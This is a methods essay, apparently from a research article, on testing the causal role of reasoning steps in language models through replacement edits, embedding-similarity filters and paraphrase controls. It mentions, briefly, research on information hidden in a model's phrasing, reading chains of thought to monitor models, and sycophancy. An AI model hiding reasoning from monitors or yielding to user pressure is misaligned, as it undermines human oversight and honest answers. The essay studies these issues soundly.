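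To study a latent treatment, researchers need a rule that takes any text and returns the treatment's value. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, call this rule the codebook function. In their example, voters read candidates' biographies, and the codebook records whether the candidate is a lawyer. Researchers could search for words such as "attorney" or have people read each biography. They argue that no single codebook is correct, since different questions call for different ones, but that some are better than others for a given question. One of their criteria is fidelity, which they describe as minimising a reader's surprise on going from the label to the text. They also warn that researchers are often tempted to give a specific measure a very general label. Reporting the effect of "The number has 19 bits" as the effect of denying the wrong answer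 would be an example.

Even a perfect codebook doesn't solve the problem that features vary together in real texts. Fong and Grimmer illustrate this with invented figures for attack advertisements and turnout. In advertisements that discuss policy, an attack lowers viewers' turnout from 50 to 39 per cent, a drop of 11 points. In other advertisements, the drop is 5 points, from 40 to 35 per cent. Half of the advertisements discuss policy, so attacks lower turnout by 8 points on average.

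But only a quarter of the attack advertisements discuss policy, compared with two thirds of the others. A researcher who assigns advertisements to people at random and compares the average turnout gets

(¼ × 39 + ¾ × 35) − (⅔ × 50 + ⅓ × 40) = 36 − 46.7 = −10.7

The extra 2.7 points come from the difference in policy content. Random assignment makes the two groups of people alike, but not the two groups of texts. Fong and Grimmer show that the simple comparison is safe if the texts' other features are independent of the attack or have no effect on turnout.

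Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, give the two quantities names. The natural effect of an attribute includes the effects of whatever usually comes with it. The isolated effect is that of the attribute alone, averaged over variations in the rest of the text:

isolated effect = E[Y(1, r) − Y(0, r)]

Here Y(1, r) is the outcome when the attribute is present and the rest of the text is r, Y(0, r) is the outcome when it is absent, and E is the average over readers and over r. The distribution of r is the same in both terms. In the turnout example, the natural effect is −10.7 points and the isolated effect is −8 points, if r follows the mix of advertisements as a whole.

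To estimate the isolated effect from existing texts, a researcher must describe "the rest of the text" in a manageable form and adjust for it. Lin and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews. They simulated each review's count of "helpful" votes based on ten categories of words, so they knew the true effect of each category. Their estimates of a category's effect became more accurate as they adjusted for more of the other nine.

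A fuller description of the rest of the text also reveals more often whether the attribute is present, which leaves few comparable texts without the attribute. Lin and colleagues had this problem with Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, where they could check their estimates against a clinical trial. Two of their descriptions were long vectors from language models, and the estimates based on them fell outside the trial's confidence interval. Compressing each vector to 200 numbers brought the estimates inside it. This is only mild evidence for compression, since all of their estimates had wide intervals that included both the trial's result and zero.

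A complete description of a text is the text itself. Fong and Grimmer point out that a particular text either has the latent treatment or lacks it, so nobody can adjust for the whole text and still vary the treatment. This is the statistical counterpart of Baumgartner's objection. Fong and Grimmer's solution, which resembles Woodward's, is to control for features that are conceptually distinct from the treatment, common, and plausibly related to the outcome.

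However, they are more permissive than an experimenter on reasoning steps should be. They treat the tone of an attack advertisement as part of the treatment because the tone is a consequence of the attack, even if someone could write an attack in a positive tone. By the same reasoning, a hint about leading zeros might count as part of expressing doubt about the 20 bits. But it is easy to write the doubt without the hint, and the hint alone could produce the whole effect. When an experimenter can write a version of the step without the extra content, it makes sense to do so.

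That freedom is the main advantage of replacement experiments over studies of existing text. But a replacement can still change several things at once, as experiments with purpose-written texts show. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles from two leading political science journals. In 66 per cent of the 29 survey experiments, some other feature of the text might have explained the result, and 97 per cent used only one text per condition. One experiment on appeals to ethnic identity compared a message that urged people to vote with one that urged them to recycle. Only the first mentioned the month of the election, so the effect of the ethnic appeal is hard to separate from the effect of the reminder.

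Using one text per condition has a further drawback. Even if the two texts differ only in the treatment, the result is established only for that pair and may depend on what the texts have in common. Fong and Grimmer recommend writing many texts for each condition, and did so in an experiment on American support for protesters in Hong Kong. For a reasoning step, a thousand rollouts from one edited sentence precisely estimate that sentence's effect after that prefix, but ten wordings with a hundred rollouts each take the same amount of sampling and are far more informative about the claim the wordings share.

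### Five criteria for a clean replacement

The following list combines the requirements from causal theory and the research on texts. None of the works discussed here gives it in this form.

1. **Definite target.** Before running the experiment, the researcher says which part of the step should change, and from what to what, clearly enough for someone else to sort sentences by it. This comes from the interventionist view that causes are variables with definite values, and from the dispute over well-defined interventions. A codebook is one way of meeting it. Egami and colleagues add that researchers should not develop a codebook on the same texts they use to estimate the effect, because they may mistake noise for a finding.
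2. **Successful change.** The new step really has the new value. This is Woodward's requirement that the intervention cause a change in X and override X's other causes. An edited sentence can meet it by construction. A resampled sentence may restate the old claim, because the model still decides what to write.
3. **Isolation.** Nothing else changes that could affect the answer and could have stayed the same. This combines Woodward's conditions against side routes and correlated causes with his later exemption for whatever the target depends on.
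4. **Stability across wordings.** Different sentences with the same new content lead to about the same distribution of answers.
5. **Unchanged processing.** The model goes on to use the new step as it would use one it had written itself. This comes from Pearl, who requires an intervention to leave all other mechanisms undisturbed.

The clearest source for the stability requirement is Woodward's *Downward Causation and Levels*. A higher-level variable counts as a cause only if all or almost all of the ways of realising its value have the same effect. Woodward intends this to exclude ambiguous manipulations. For reasoning steps, it amounts to the epidemiologists' consistency requirement, with wordings of a step in place of versions of a treatment.

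Results can be stable across wordings even when the experiment has not isolated the step's content. If every wording of a doubt includes the same hint, the results will be stable, but the hint may be responsible for them. Conversely, an experimenter may match two sentences on every feature that seems to matter and find that a third wording gives a different result, which suggests that the list of features is missing something relevant.

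Unchanged processing is the hardest of the five to state exactly. In one sense a replacement always satisfies it, because the model's weights stay the same and so does the function from text to next-token probabilities. But a replacement can change the kind of work the model does. A strange sentence may lead the model to check the step when it would otherwise have built on it. As with the shop whose staff notice a hired crowd, one could add "the model starts checking" as a variable and call the problem a failure of isolation. Unchanged processing is still worth a separate entry, because experimenters can't test for it by comparing the old and new sentences. They have to look at what the model writes next.

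Badly damaged text is a simple case. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) includes a scale for grading a response's fluency, from a "broken 'stutter'" to a natural, human-like continuation. An edited step near the bottom of such a scale might have the intended content, yet we could learn very little from it about how the model uses that kind of content.

### Scoring the four replacements

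The target is the step's stated total, which the intervention changes from 20 to 19. This target is definite enough and is the same for all four example sentences, so the table covers only the other criteria. The entries for stability and processing are predictions, because nobody has tested these sentences.

| | Rewording | Changed number | Doubt | Decimal plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Successful change** | No, the total is still 20 | Yes | No, still 20 but less certain | No, it states no total |
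| **Isolation** | Nearly, it is a little longer | No, the multiplication is now false | No, it adds a hint | No, the role and method change |
| **Stability across wordings** | Likely | Uncertain | Unlikely, as other doubts give no hint | Unlikely, as other plans lead elsewhere |
| **Unchanged processing** | Likely | Doubtful, the model may see the error | Likely | Likely |

The rewording is meant to leave the total unchanged, so it serves as a control that shows how much the answers change when only the wording does.

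Of the other three, only the changed number hits the target, and it is probably also the sentence the model would be least likely to write. The model should be more likely to write the doubt or the decimal plan, because in the case study it mentioned the leading zero and turned to decimal on its own. The two aims often conflict like this, because the sentences that fit most naturally into a chain of thought tend to differ from the original in several ways, and the smallest edits can leave a sentence that makes no sense.

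A better experiment would leave out the multiplication and compare "The number has 20 bits" with "The number has 19 bits". These match in length, role, style and confidence, and neither contains a false calculation. Because the baseline is then no longer the model's own step, the experimenter should also check that the shortened version with 20 leads to roughly the same answers as the original. The model can still compute from the question that five times four is not 19, so this change reduces the doubt about processing but does not remove it.

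### When a coarse edit is good enough

One could object that these criteria are too strict, since many coarse variables work well in science. In Woodward's example, once we know a gas's temperature, further detail about the motion of individual molecules makes almost no difference to its pressure. Similarly, if every way of denying the 20 bits led to the same answers, we wouldn't need to distinguish them.

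The objection can be extended, because a coarse edit can be well defined even when its versions have different effects, as long as the question is equally coarse and the experimenter says how often each version occurs. Fong and Grimmer's average effect is one example, since it depends on the mix of other features in the texts. Another is the comparison that Bogdan and colleagues make by resampling. It tests whether it matters that the model wrote this sentence here rather than something else it might have written. That question has a definite answer because the model's own probabilities determine how often each alternative occurs. Similarly, the decimal plan, which does so badly in the table, would be a good replacement for testing whether turning to decimal at this point helps.

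This is right, so the criteria apply to a replacement together with a question. Researchers can also redefine the target to include features they can't separate, but Fong and Grimmer warn that this greatly complicates the connection between an experiment and its theory.

The complication is serious for faithfulness, because a person who monitors a model by reading its reasoning relies on what particular sentences claim. Suppose resampling the tempting step changes the answers a great deal, but only because many of the alternatives happen to mention leading zeros. The step then matters in the coarse sense, but the model might have given the same answers if the step had stated a different total.

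## Embedding similarity as a test of changed content

A researcher who resamples a reasoning step does not choose the new sentence, so needs a way to tell whether it differs from the old one. Reading every sentence is rarely practical. Bogdan and colleagues sampled 100 rollouts for each sentence in 20 chains of thought, which averaged 144 sentences each, producing about 288,000 new sentences. They compared the old and new sentences using a sentence encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a vector called an embedding. Software can compare two texts by comparing their embeddings.

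### How an encoder compares two sentences

Their encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is a small model with six layers and about 22 million parameters. It computes a vector of 384 numbers for each token, averages these vectors, and scales the average to length one (*Semantic Centroids and Hierarchical Density-Based Clustering for Cross-Document Software Coreference Resolution*, 2026).

Developers usually train encoders on pairs of texts that belong together, such as paraphrases. Training pulls the two embeddings in a pair towards each other and pushes them away from the embeddings of other texts. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, use a common version of this contrastive method. For one text, the quantity that training reduces is

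loss = −ln [ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + Σ exp(s⁻)) ]

where s⁺ is the text's similarity to its true partner, each s⁻ is its similarity to a wrong partner, and the sum runs over the wrong partners. If the wrong partners are random texts, most of them will be about something else, and an encoder can achieve a low loss just by separating topics. Such training does little to make it sensitive to a single "not".

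The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. For example, a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3) both have length 5, so their cosine is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. The cosine of a and (5, 0) is 15 / 25 = 0.6. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

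The vector (1.76, 4.68) also has a cosine of 0.96 with a, but it lies on the opposite side of a from b. Two replacements can therefore be equally similar to the original step but differ from it in unrelated ways.

### Counterfactual importance

Bogdan and colleagues ran R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten problems from MATH, a standard set of competition problems. For each problem they kept one chain of thought that reached the right answer and one that didn't. They analysed only the sentences before the point at which more than 98 per cent of rollouts gave the same answer.

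Let S be the original sentence and T the sentence that the model writes in its place. Their measure, counterfactual importance, is

importance(S) = D[ P(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ P(A) ]

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, P(A) is the distribution of answers after S, and P(A′ | T ≉ S) is the distribution of answers after T, using only the rollouts in which T counts as different from S. A new sentence counts as different if its cosine with the original is below 0.8.

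Without a filter, resampled sentences that restate the original step can hide the effect of those that change it. As a made-up example, suppose half of the rollouts from the tempting step in the bits problem end in 19. Of 100 resampled sentences, 70 restate the step, and half of their rollouts also end in 19. The other 30 switch to decimal, and 80 per cent of their rollouts end in 19. Across all 100 rollouts, 59 per cent end in 19, and the divergence from an even split is only 0.02 nats. If the filter removes the 70 restatements, the divergence rises to 0.19 nats.

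Filtering also leaves fewer rollouts. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimates become noisy when fewer than about ten of the new sentences count as different. With ten rollouts, the standard error of a percentage can reach 16 percentage points.

The researchers had GPT-4o sort the sentences into eight categories. Calculations made up 33 per cent of the sentences, recalled facts 20 per cent, plans 16 per cent, and expressions of doubt, including decisions to backtrack, 14 per cent. Plans and doubts had the highest counterfactual importance on average, and a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed a similar pattern. When the researchers instead forced an answer before and after each sentence, calculations produced the largest shifts. They suggest this is because a calculation may supply the number for the answer even though an earlier plan had already made that calculation almost inevitable.

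They also measured how one sentence affects a later one, by comparing how often the later sentence appears when the model keeps the earlier one and when it writes something different. In a problem about page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of "Starting with the 4's" by 39 percentage points. A sentence counts as having appeared if some sentence in the rollout has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. The same cutoff therefore has to establish both when two sentences have the same content and when they differ.

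### What a cosine of 0.8 means

The cutoff of 0.8 is the median similarity between the original sentences and their resampled replacements. Macar and colleagues also use a below-median filter. A median always splits the data in half, so it doesn't mark the point at which a sentence stops making the same claim. If a model repeated itself almost word for word, the median might be 0.97, and trivial rewordings would count as different. If its sentences varied widely, the median might be 0.5, and only sentences quite unlike the original would count as different.

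One way to choose a more meaningful cutoff is to check it against human judgement. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same encoder, with a cutoff of 0.85, to find redundant reasoning steps. To validate the cutoff, researchers examined 100 chains of thought per dataset, ranked the models by how repetitive their reasoning seemed, and compared that ranking with the one each cutoff produced. This shows that the cutoff is reasonable for measuring repetition across a whole text, which is an easier task than deciding whether two sentences make the same claim.

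Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared cosine scores from six encoders with human ratings of sentence pairs from a standard benchmark. On the ratings scale, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, 0.8 means that two sentences are mostly equivalent but differ in unimportant details, and 0.6 means that some important information differs or is missing. Of the pairs to which all-MiniLM-L6-v2 gave a cosine of 0.8 or more, people rated only 63.9 per cent at 0.8 or higher. If reasoning steps behave similarly, a sizeable minority of the sentences that the filter treats as repeats differ in something that matters.

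Cutoffs also don't carry over from one encoder to another. For three of Tacheny's encoders, including all-MiniLM-L6-v2, people rated pairs with a cosine near 0.8 at 0.70 to 0.76 on average. For two others the average was about 0.2, which means the sentences shared little more than a topic. Yet all six encoders ranked the pairs by similarity about equally well. Tacheny shows that converting each encoder's scores to the human scale removes most of the disagreement between them. But the conversion never changes the order of two pairs, so it can't help if an encoder scores a negated sentence as closer to the original than a paraphrase is.

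### Negation, hedging and numbers

Encoders often place a sentence closer to its negation than to a paraphrase. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, gives the example "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", which the benchmark's human raters judged nearly equivalent to "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Of nine encoders, eight put the first sentence closer to its negation than to this paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally. The effect is weaker over the whole dataset. For pairs that people rated 0.8 or higher, the paraphrase was closer than the negation in 77 per cent of cases. For pairs rated 0.6 to 0.8, the negation was closer about half the time.

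Sentence length probably makes this worse, because one small word has little influence on an average over many tokens. Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, use a long sentence saying that additional funding "may be available" for a grant programme. Changing "may" to "may very well" gives a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not" gives 0.98, so by this measure the reversal is the smaller change.

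Degrees of confidence are also difficult to distinguish by embedding similarity. Truong and colleagues tested all-mpnet-base-v2, a popular encoder, on the sentence "Global warming is real". Its cosine similarity with "Global warming is a hoax" was 0.81, higher than the 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real".

The most systematic evidence comes from *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), which audits software that uses cosine cutoffs to check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. All 56 rewrites that broke the meaning had a cosine between 0.832 and 0.9997 with the original. For example, the cosine was 0.96 when "Withhold the study drug" became "Administer the study drug". The encoder did worst on changed quantities and on instructions weakened from "must" to "should", rather than on negations. In one set of texts, every weakened instruction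 scored as more similar to its original than any faithful rewrite did.

In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested how well encoders, including all-MiniLM-L6-v2, handle numbers. They wrote 1,000 financial questions, such as who owns over 15 per cent of a company, each with two answers that differed only in a number, and checked whether the right answer was closer to the question. Thirteen encoders averaged 54 per cent, barely above chance, and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 scored 50.6 per cent on the main version. This task is harder than detecting that a number has changed, because it requires knowing that 20 is more than 15.

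Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, made a more direct comparison by testing whether 24 encoders place "2 meters" closer to "2.5 meters" than to "7 meters", and did the same for many other quantities. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 got about 70 per cent of these comparisons right, against 50 per cent by chance. Two other encoders placed "2.5 meters" closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because the shared ".5" mattered more than the size of the number. Similarity followed spelling more than numerical value in most of the encoders, but not in all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

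### The edits that the filter removes

These failures raise a serious objection to using a low cosine as evidence that a replacement is suitable. The most isolated edits, which only change one number or add a "not", tend to have the highest cosines, so a filter that discards similar sentences will tend to discard them. It keeps sentences that differ in topic, method or role, which are the most likely to bring side changes.

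The table applies the filter to the four example replacements for "Five digits at four bits each give 20 bits". The similarities are invented for illustration.

| | Rewording | Changed number | Doubt | Decimal plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cosine with the original (invented)** | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| **Filter at 0.8** | Keep | Discard | Discard | Keep |
| **Stated total** | 20 | 19 | 20, with a doubt | None |

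The filter discards the only sentence that changes the total from 20 to 19, which is the change the experimenter wants, and keeps the rewording, which changes nothing of interest. The scores are invented, but their order is realistic. Frias compared reversals that kept most of the wording with faithful restatements that replaced it, and the restatement moved the embedding further in all 180 comparisons.

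This can prevent the importance score from measuring the effect of the claim in a step. Suppose one model copies whatever total it has written and another ignores it. In both models, switching to decimal raises the share of rollouts that end in 19 from 50 to 80 per cent. If the filter keeps only the decimal plans, the tempting step scores 0.19 nats for both. But if an experimenter wrote 19 into the step, the share might rise to 95 per cent in the first model and stay at 50 per cent in the second.

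How much this matters for *Thought Anchors* depends on how often small edits stay above 0.8 and how often the model writes them. Frias's edits all scored above 0.8, but they were short instructions about software or clinical work, and the audit used a different encoder, so the scores don't transfer directly. In a very short step such as "The number has 20 bits", the number is a large part of the text, so changing it might push the cosine below the cutoff. The objection is therefore probably strongest for long sentences. It would be easy to test by changing one number in each calculation from the 20 chains of thought and counting how many of the edited sentences the filter discards.

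The filter may affect calculations more than plans, because Bogdan and colleagues found that a resampled calculation is usually another calculation and that calculations diverge from the original less often than plans or doubts do. Many of the discarded sentences must be true repeats, but some could contain the same calculation with a different result, and those would show whether the result matters. So the low counterfactual importance of calculations does not establish that models make little use of the numbers in them.

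The finding about plans is more secure, because part of the evidence for it does not depend on the encoder. Bogdan and colleagues also looked at attention heads, the components of a transformer that draw information from earlier tokens. Some heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and these heads attend to plans and doubts much more than to calculations. This is only indirect evidence that plans are important, because attention is not the same as causal influence. The two measures also give different results for sentences that check earlier work, which receive a lot of attention but have low counterfactual importance.

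Bogdan and colleagues used the filter to remove repeats from a resampling estimate. They never offered it as proof that a replacement changed only one thing, and their coarse comparison doesn't require that isolation. A rough filter is better than none if most of the resampled sentences are repeats, and theirs takes little compute and is easy to reproduce.

This is a good answer to the objection that the study fails to isolate a claim, but a less convincing defence of the estimate itself. "Five digits at four bits each give 19 bits" is not a repeat, and if the model sometimes writes it, it belongs among the alternatives. Leaving it out biases even the coarse comparison. Repeats can also be counted as alternatives. One of the published alternatives to the plan to convert to decimal begins "Let me try converting the number to decimal first". This is the same plan in fewer words, and if its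 cosine with the longer original is below 0.8, the measure compares the plan with itself.

### Encoders trained to register negation

A natural remedy is to train a better encoder. Truong and colleagues retrained all-mpnet-base-v2 on about 248,000 triples, each containing a sentence, a hedged version as its correct match, and a negated version as an incorrect match. Because the negated version shares most of its words with the original, topic alone is no longer enough to identify the correct match. The cosine between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39, and the cosine with the "no doubt" sentence rose from 0.78 to 0.85. The average score on four negation tests rose from 32 to 54, but the score for retrieving relevant documents fell from 43 to 36.

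Using hedged sentences as true partners is a drawback for reasoning steps, because it trains the encoder to put "The number has 20 bits" close to "The number probably has 20 bits". A filter based on this encoder would be more likely to discard changes in confidence.

Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, retrained the same encoder on dictionary entries, using altered definitions as incorrect matches. The probability that a correct definition scores higher than a negated one rose from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.98, but the retrained encoder was worse at finding paraphrases of noun phrases. Cao avoids retraining by giving more weight to the embedding dimensions that best separate paraphrases from negations. A researcher can then use the weighted embedding for negation and the unweighted one for topics, but has to decide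 in advance which difference matters.

Reweighting embedding dimensions seems to help little with numbers. Opitz and Michail fitted a regression that could give more weight to the dimensions that carried information about physical quantities. On a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking, the average score rose only from 33 to 36, and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 did not improve.

Frias's results suggest a more general difficulty. The two strongest encoders separated reversals from paraphrases fairly well when both kept about the same amount of the original wording, so they are sensitive to meaning. But the best cutoff depended heavily on how much wording the two texts shared. Replacing the audited system's encoder with one of these two, while keeping a single cutoff, gave results no better than chance on new texts. The tests used ten pairs per condition, so the exact figures may not hold up in larger samples.

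Even an encoder that captured meaning perfectly would return only one number for each pair of sentences. A low cosine would be good evidence that the content had changed, but the change could be in the total, the method, the confidence or all three. To find out which, the experimenter needs a separate check for each feature. Some checks are simple. In the bits problem, a short program that extracts the stated total would correctly sort all four example sentences without an encoder.

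## Paraphrases as a control for wording

A program that extracts the stated total can confirm that a new step gives 19 bits instead of 20. But the rest of the sentence may have changed too, and the program can't show whether that affected the answer. One way to find out is to paraphrase the step, rewording it without changing its content, and see how much the answers change. This test depends on what counts as the same content.

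### Strict and loose paraphrases

*Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024) notes that paraphrase has no universally accepted definition. Under the strict definition, two texts are paraphrases only if they mean exactly the same thing. Bhagat and Hovy explain in *What Is a Paraphrase?* (2013) that linguists usually accept approximately the same meaning. The paper lists 25 ways to produce these "quasi-paraphrases", from swapping in a synonym to replacing "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" with "Google bought YouTube".

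Their definition deliberately ignores changes of modality, such as adding "might" or "must". They count a statement that school buses "seat" 40 students each as a paraphrase of one that the buses "might accommodate" 40. They also allow approximately equal numbers, such as "at least 23" soldiers and "about 25". Two annotators judged sample pairs and on average accepted as paraphrases 80 per cent of those with changed modality and 95 per cent of those with approximate numbers.

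A loose definition of paraphrase may be fine for a search engine, but not for a reasoning step. It would count "The number might have 20 bits" as a paraphrase of "The number has 20 bits", and could let "about 20 bits" pass for "19 bits". An experimenter who wants to vary only the wording needs a strict definition, or at least a list of differences that the paraphrase must not introduce.

### Training a classifier to recognise paraphrases

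Researchers who have thousands of sentences to check often rely on a classifier trained on sentence pairs that people have labelled as paraphrases or not. What the classifier learns depends heavily on which pairs its developers choose.

In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) found that only about 1,000 of the 400,000 pairs in a widely used dataset of questions from the website Quora contained exactly the same words, and only 20 per cent of those were not paraphrases. A classifier could therefore do well on the dataset by accepting any pair with the same words, even though it would wrongly accept "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" as paraphrases.

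PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) is a dataset of sentence pairs that share most of their words but don't always share a meaning. A program swapped words of the same type within a sentence, such as two place names, and a language model filtered out unnatural results. Most of these swaps changed the meaning. To get more true paraphrases, Zhang and colleagues also translated sentences from Wikipedia into German and back. Five people judged whether each pair was a paraphrase, and the dataset has 108,463 pairs.

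After training on ordinary question pairs, BERT, a leading language model at the time, scored 90.5 per cent on such pairs but only 33.5 per cent on PAWS question pairs. About 31 per cent of the PAWS pairs are true paraphrases, so a classifier that labelled every pair a paraphrase would have done almost as well. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's PAWS score to 85.0 per cent without lowering its score on ordinary pairs.

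Later work showed that this solved only part of the problem. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) looked for paraphrases that share as few words as possible. In *PARAPHRASUS*, Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024) trained a classifier on PAWS. It misclassified 15.2 per cent of test pairs of the same kind, but 54.1 per cent of 338 naturally written pairs with very similar meanings.

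Researchers can now ask a language model whether two sentences are paraphrases, but the answer depends on how they word the question. Michail and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 8B, a small 2024 model. When they asked whether two sentences were "paraphrases", it rejected 9 per cent of a set of true paraphrases. When they asked whether the sentences were "semantically equivalent", it rejected 35 per cent, though it also accepted fewer false paraphrases. Current models are much stronger, but researchers still have to decide which definition a model should apply. Two human annotators, a semantics expert and a student, also disagreed on the labels for 56 of the 338 pairs.

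### Rewording as a test and as a baseline

The simpler use of a paraphrase is to test whether rewording a step changes the answers. If it does, something other than the step's intended content affects them. Lanham and colleagues used paraphrases this way to look for information hidden in a model's phrasing.

A paraphrase can also serve as a comparison arm, showing how much of an edit's effect might come from rewording alone. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9 per cent of cases. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence, the model changed its answer in 14.1 per cent of cases. The difference was not statistically significant, so the first figure alone does not establish gender bias.

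They then re-examined an earlier study that had found that models were sensitive to patients' gender and to the style of the text. Only 5 of 120 tests showed an effect beyond that of paraphrasing. The same comparison did confirm a gender bias when models had to guess people's occupations from short biographies. All of these experiments edited prompts, but the same problem arises when editing reasoning steps.

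For a fair comparison, Yang and colleagues instruct the paraphrasing model to change about the same share of tokens as the edit does, because a paraphrase that replaces half the sentence will probably disturb a model more than a one-word edit. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes a similar control for pictures, in which the image editor is also told to produce a version that preserves the content. The two versions should have similar flaws because the same editor made both.

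Researchers who test several wordings of each condition can compare the spread between conditions with the spread between wordings of the same condition. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) did this in a study of sycophancy, the tendency of models to give in to a user's pressure, and found that the spread between conditions was 2.1 times the spread between wordings.

### What the subtraction assumes

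Suppose that 50 per cent of the rollouts from the tempting step in the bits problem end in 19. (All the figures in this example are invented.) A language model writes two replacements in its own tidy style. One is a paraphrase that still gives a total of 20, and 58 per cent of its rollouts end in 19. The other is an edit that gives a total of 19, and the share is 88 per cent. The estimated effect of the new total is

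(88 − 50) − (58 − 50) = 38 − 8 = 30 percentage points

The 50 per cent cancels out, so this is the difference between the edit and the paraphrase. It measures the effect of the total only if the side changes in both sentences have the same effect.

That assumption can easily fail. If the experimenter instead changes "20" to "19" by hand, the edit introduces no new style to correct for. If 80 per cent of the edited sentence's rollouts end in 19, the effect is 30 points, and subtracting the 8 points would wrongly reduce it to 22.

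As in the incubator case, subtraction also requires the two effects, here those of the total and the wording, to add up. An experimenter can check this by writing both totals in both wordings. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) uses a design of this kind, with correct and incorrect responses that each appear with and without a formatting label. For the bits problem, the four versions might give these results:

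| Share of rollouts ending in 19 (invented) | Total of 20 | Total of 19 | Effect of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model's own wording** | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| **Paraphrased wording** | 58% | 88% | 30 points |

Here the effects are additive. If the 88 were 70, the new total would have an effect of 30 points in one wording and 12 in the other, and neither figure could be reported as the total's general effect.

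Subtraction can also hide a real effect if the experimenter records only the size of each shift and not its direction. Suppose a new total raises the share by 4 points on every problem, while rewording raises it by 8 points on half of the problems and lowers it by 8 on the rest. An edit that does both moves the share by +12 or −4, an average size of 8 points. A paraphrase alone has the same average size, so after subtraction the total seems to have no effect. If the signs are kept, the edit averages +4 and the paraphrase averages 0, which gives the correct difference of 4. Yang and colleagues provide a regression that keeps the signs for edits with a natural direction, such as male to female or the reverse.

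### Paraphrases that removed doubt

The experiments by von Recum and colleagues give the best evidence on what paraphrasing does to a chain of thought. They tested nine open-weight models on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems, all of which the models could solve. Their seven interventions were a paraphrase, a correct next step from another model, a wrong reasoning step, false facts, the opening of an unrelated chain of thought, Wikipedia text and random characters. They sampled about 2.9 million chains of thought. They counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations from an interruption point were correct.

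The researchers instructed a language model to paraphrase the reasoning while preserving every piece of information and the order of the steps. To check the results, they had GPT-5.1 compare 100 paraphrased chains from each subject with the originals. It judged 93 per cent of the mathematics chains, 92 per cent of the logic chains and 98 per cent of the science chains to be logically equivalent to the originals.

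The researchers also used a classifier, which agreed closely with human annotators, to mark sentences as doubtful if they indicated that earlier reasoning contained an error or something irrelevant. The share of doubtful sentences was 0.153 in undisturbed reasoning. The six interventions other than paraphrasing raised this share for about five sentences, as the models responded to something odd by reconsidering. Paraphrasing lowered it to 0.068 in the rewritten text and 0.076 in what the models wrote next, so the models seem to have continued in the paraphrase's more assertive style.

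Paraphrasing also reduced accuracy. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the model from the bits case study, had a robustness score of 81.3 per cent on mathematics after a paraphrase of roughly the first tenth of its reasoning, compared with 99.0 per cent after a correct step from another model at the same point. By the same comparison, six of the nine models lost between 6 and 19 percentage points, and the other three lost less than one. Some other interventions did more damage to particular models, but paraphrasing lowered accuracy most consistently.

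Seven of the models also wrote less after a paraphrase, three of them by about 60 per cent. von Recum and colleagues suggest that models that express less doubt stop too early and make more mistakes. This explanation fits several of the models but not all. QwQ-32B's reasoning became 44 per cent shorter on average, but the model lost almost no accuracy in mathematics. Llama-Nemotron-8B lost the most accuracy, yet its reasoning more than tripled in length.

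The paraphrase rewrites the whole chain up to the interruption, while the other interventions alter or add only one step, so its more consistent effect may come partly from the amount of text it changes. Late paraphrases, which rewrite the most text, did less harm than early ones, but that could be because little reasoning remained to go wrong. Paraphrasing a single step, as *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) does for a different purpose, would make the comparison fairer.

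### Is doubt style or content?

von Recum and colleagues conclude that the models are "not style-invariant". On this reading, the paraphrase preserved the content and changed the style, and expressed doubt is part of the style. The paraphrase was then fat-handed as a manipulation of wording, because it also removed doubts that would have led the model to check its work.

But the doubt could equally be considered part of the content. The classifier was meant to detect sentences indicating that earlier reasoning was wrong or irrelevant, which is a claim that can be true or false. In one published example, the model writes a two-digit number as 10a + b and then remarks that "maybe there's a simpler way to think about it". The paraphrase turns this tentative idea into a decision, stating that "for simplicity, we can directly use N". If that is a change of content, the rewriter failed to produce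 a strict paraphrase, and the experiment provides little evidence about how models respond to style.

GPT-5.1's check covered only logical equivalence, so it can't settle this. Two chains of thought can contain the same derivation but differ in every expression of doubt.

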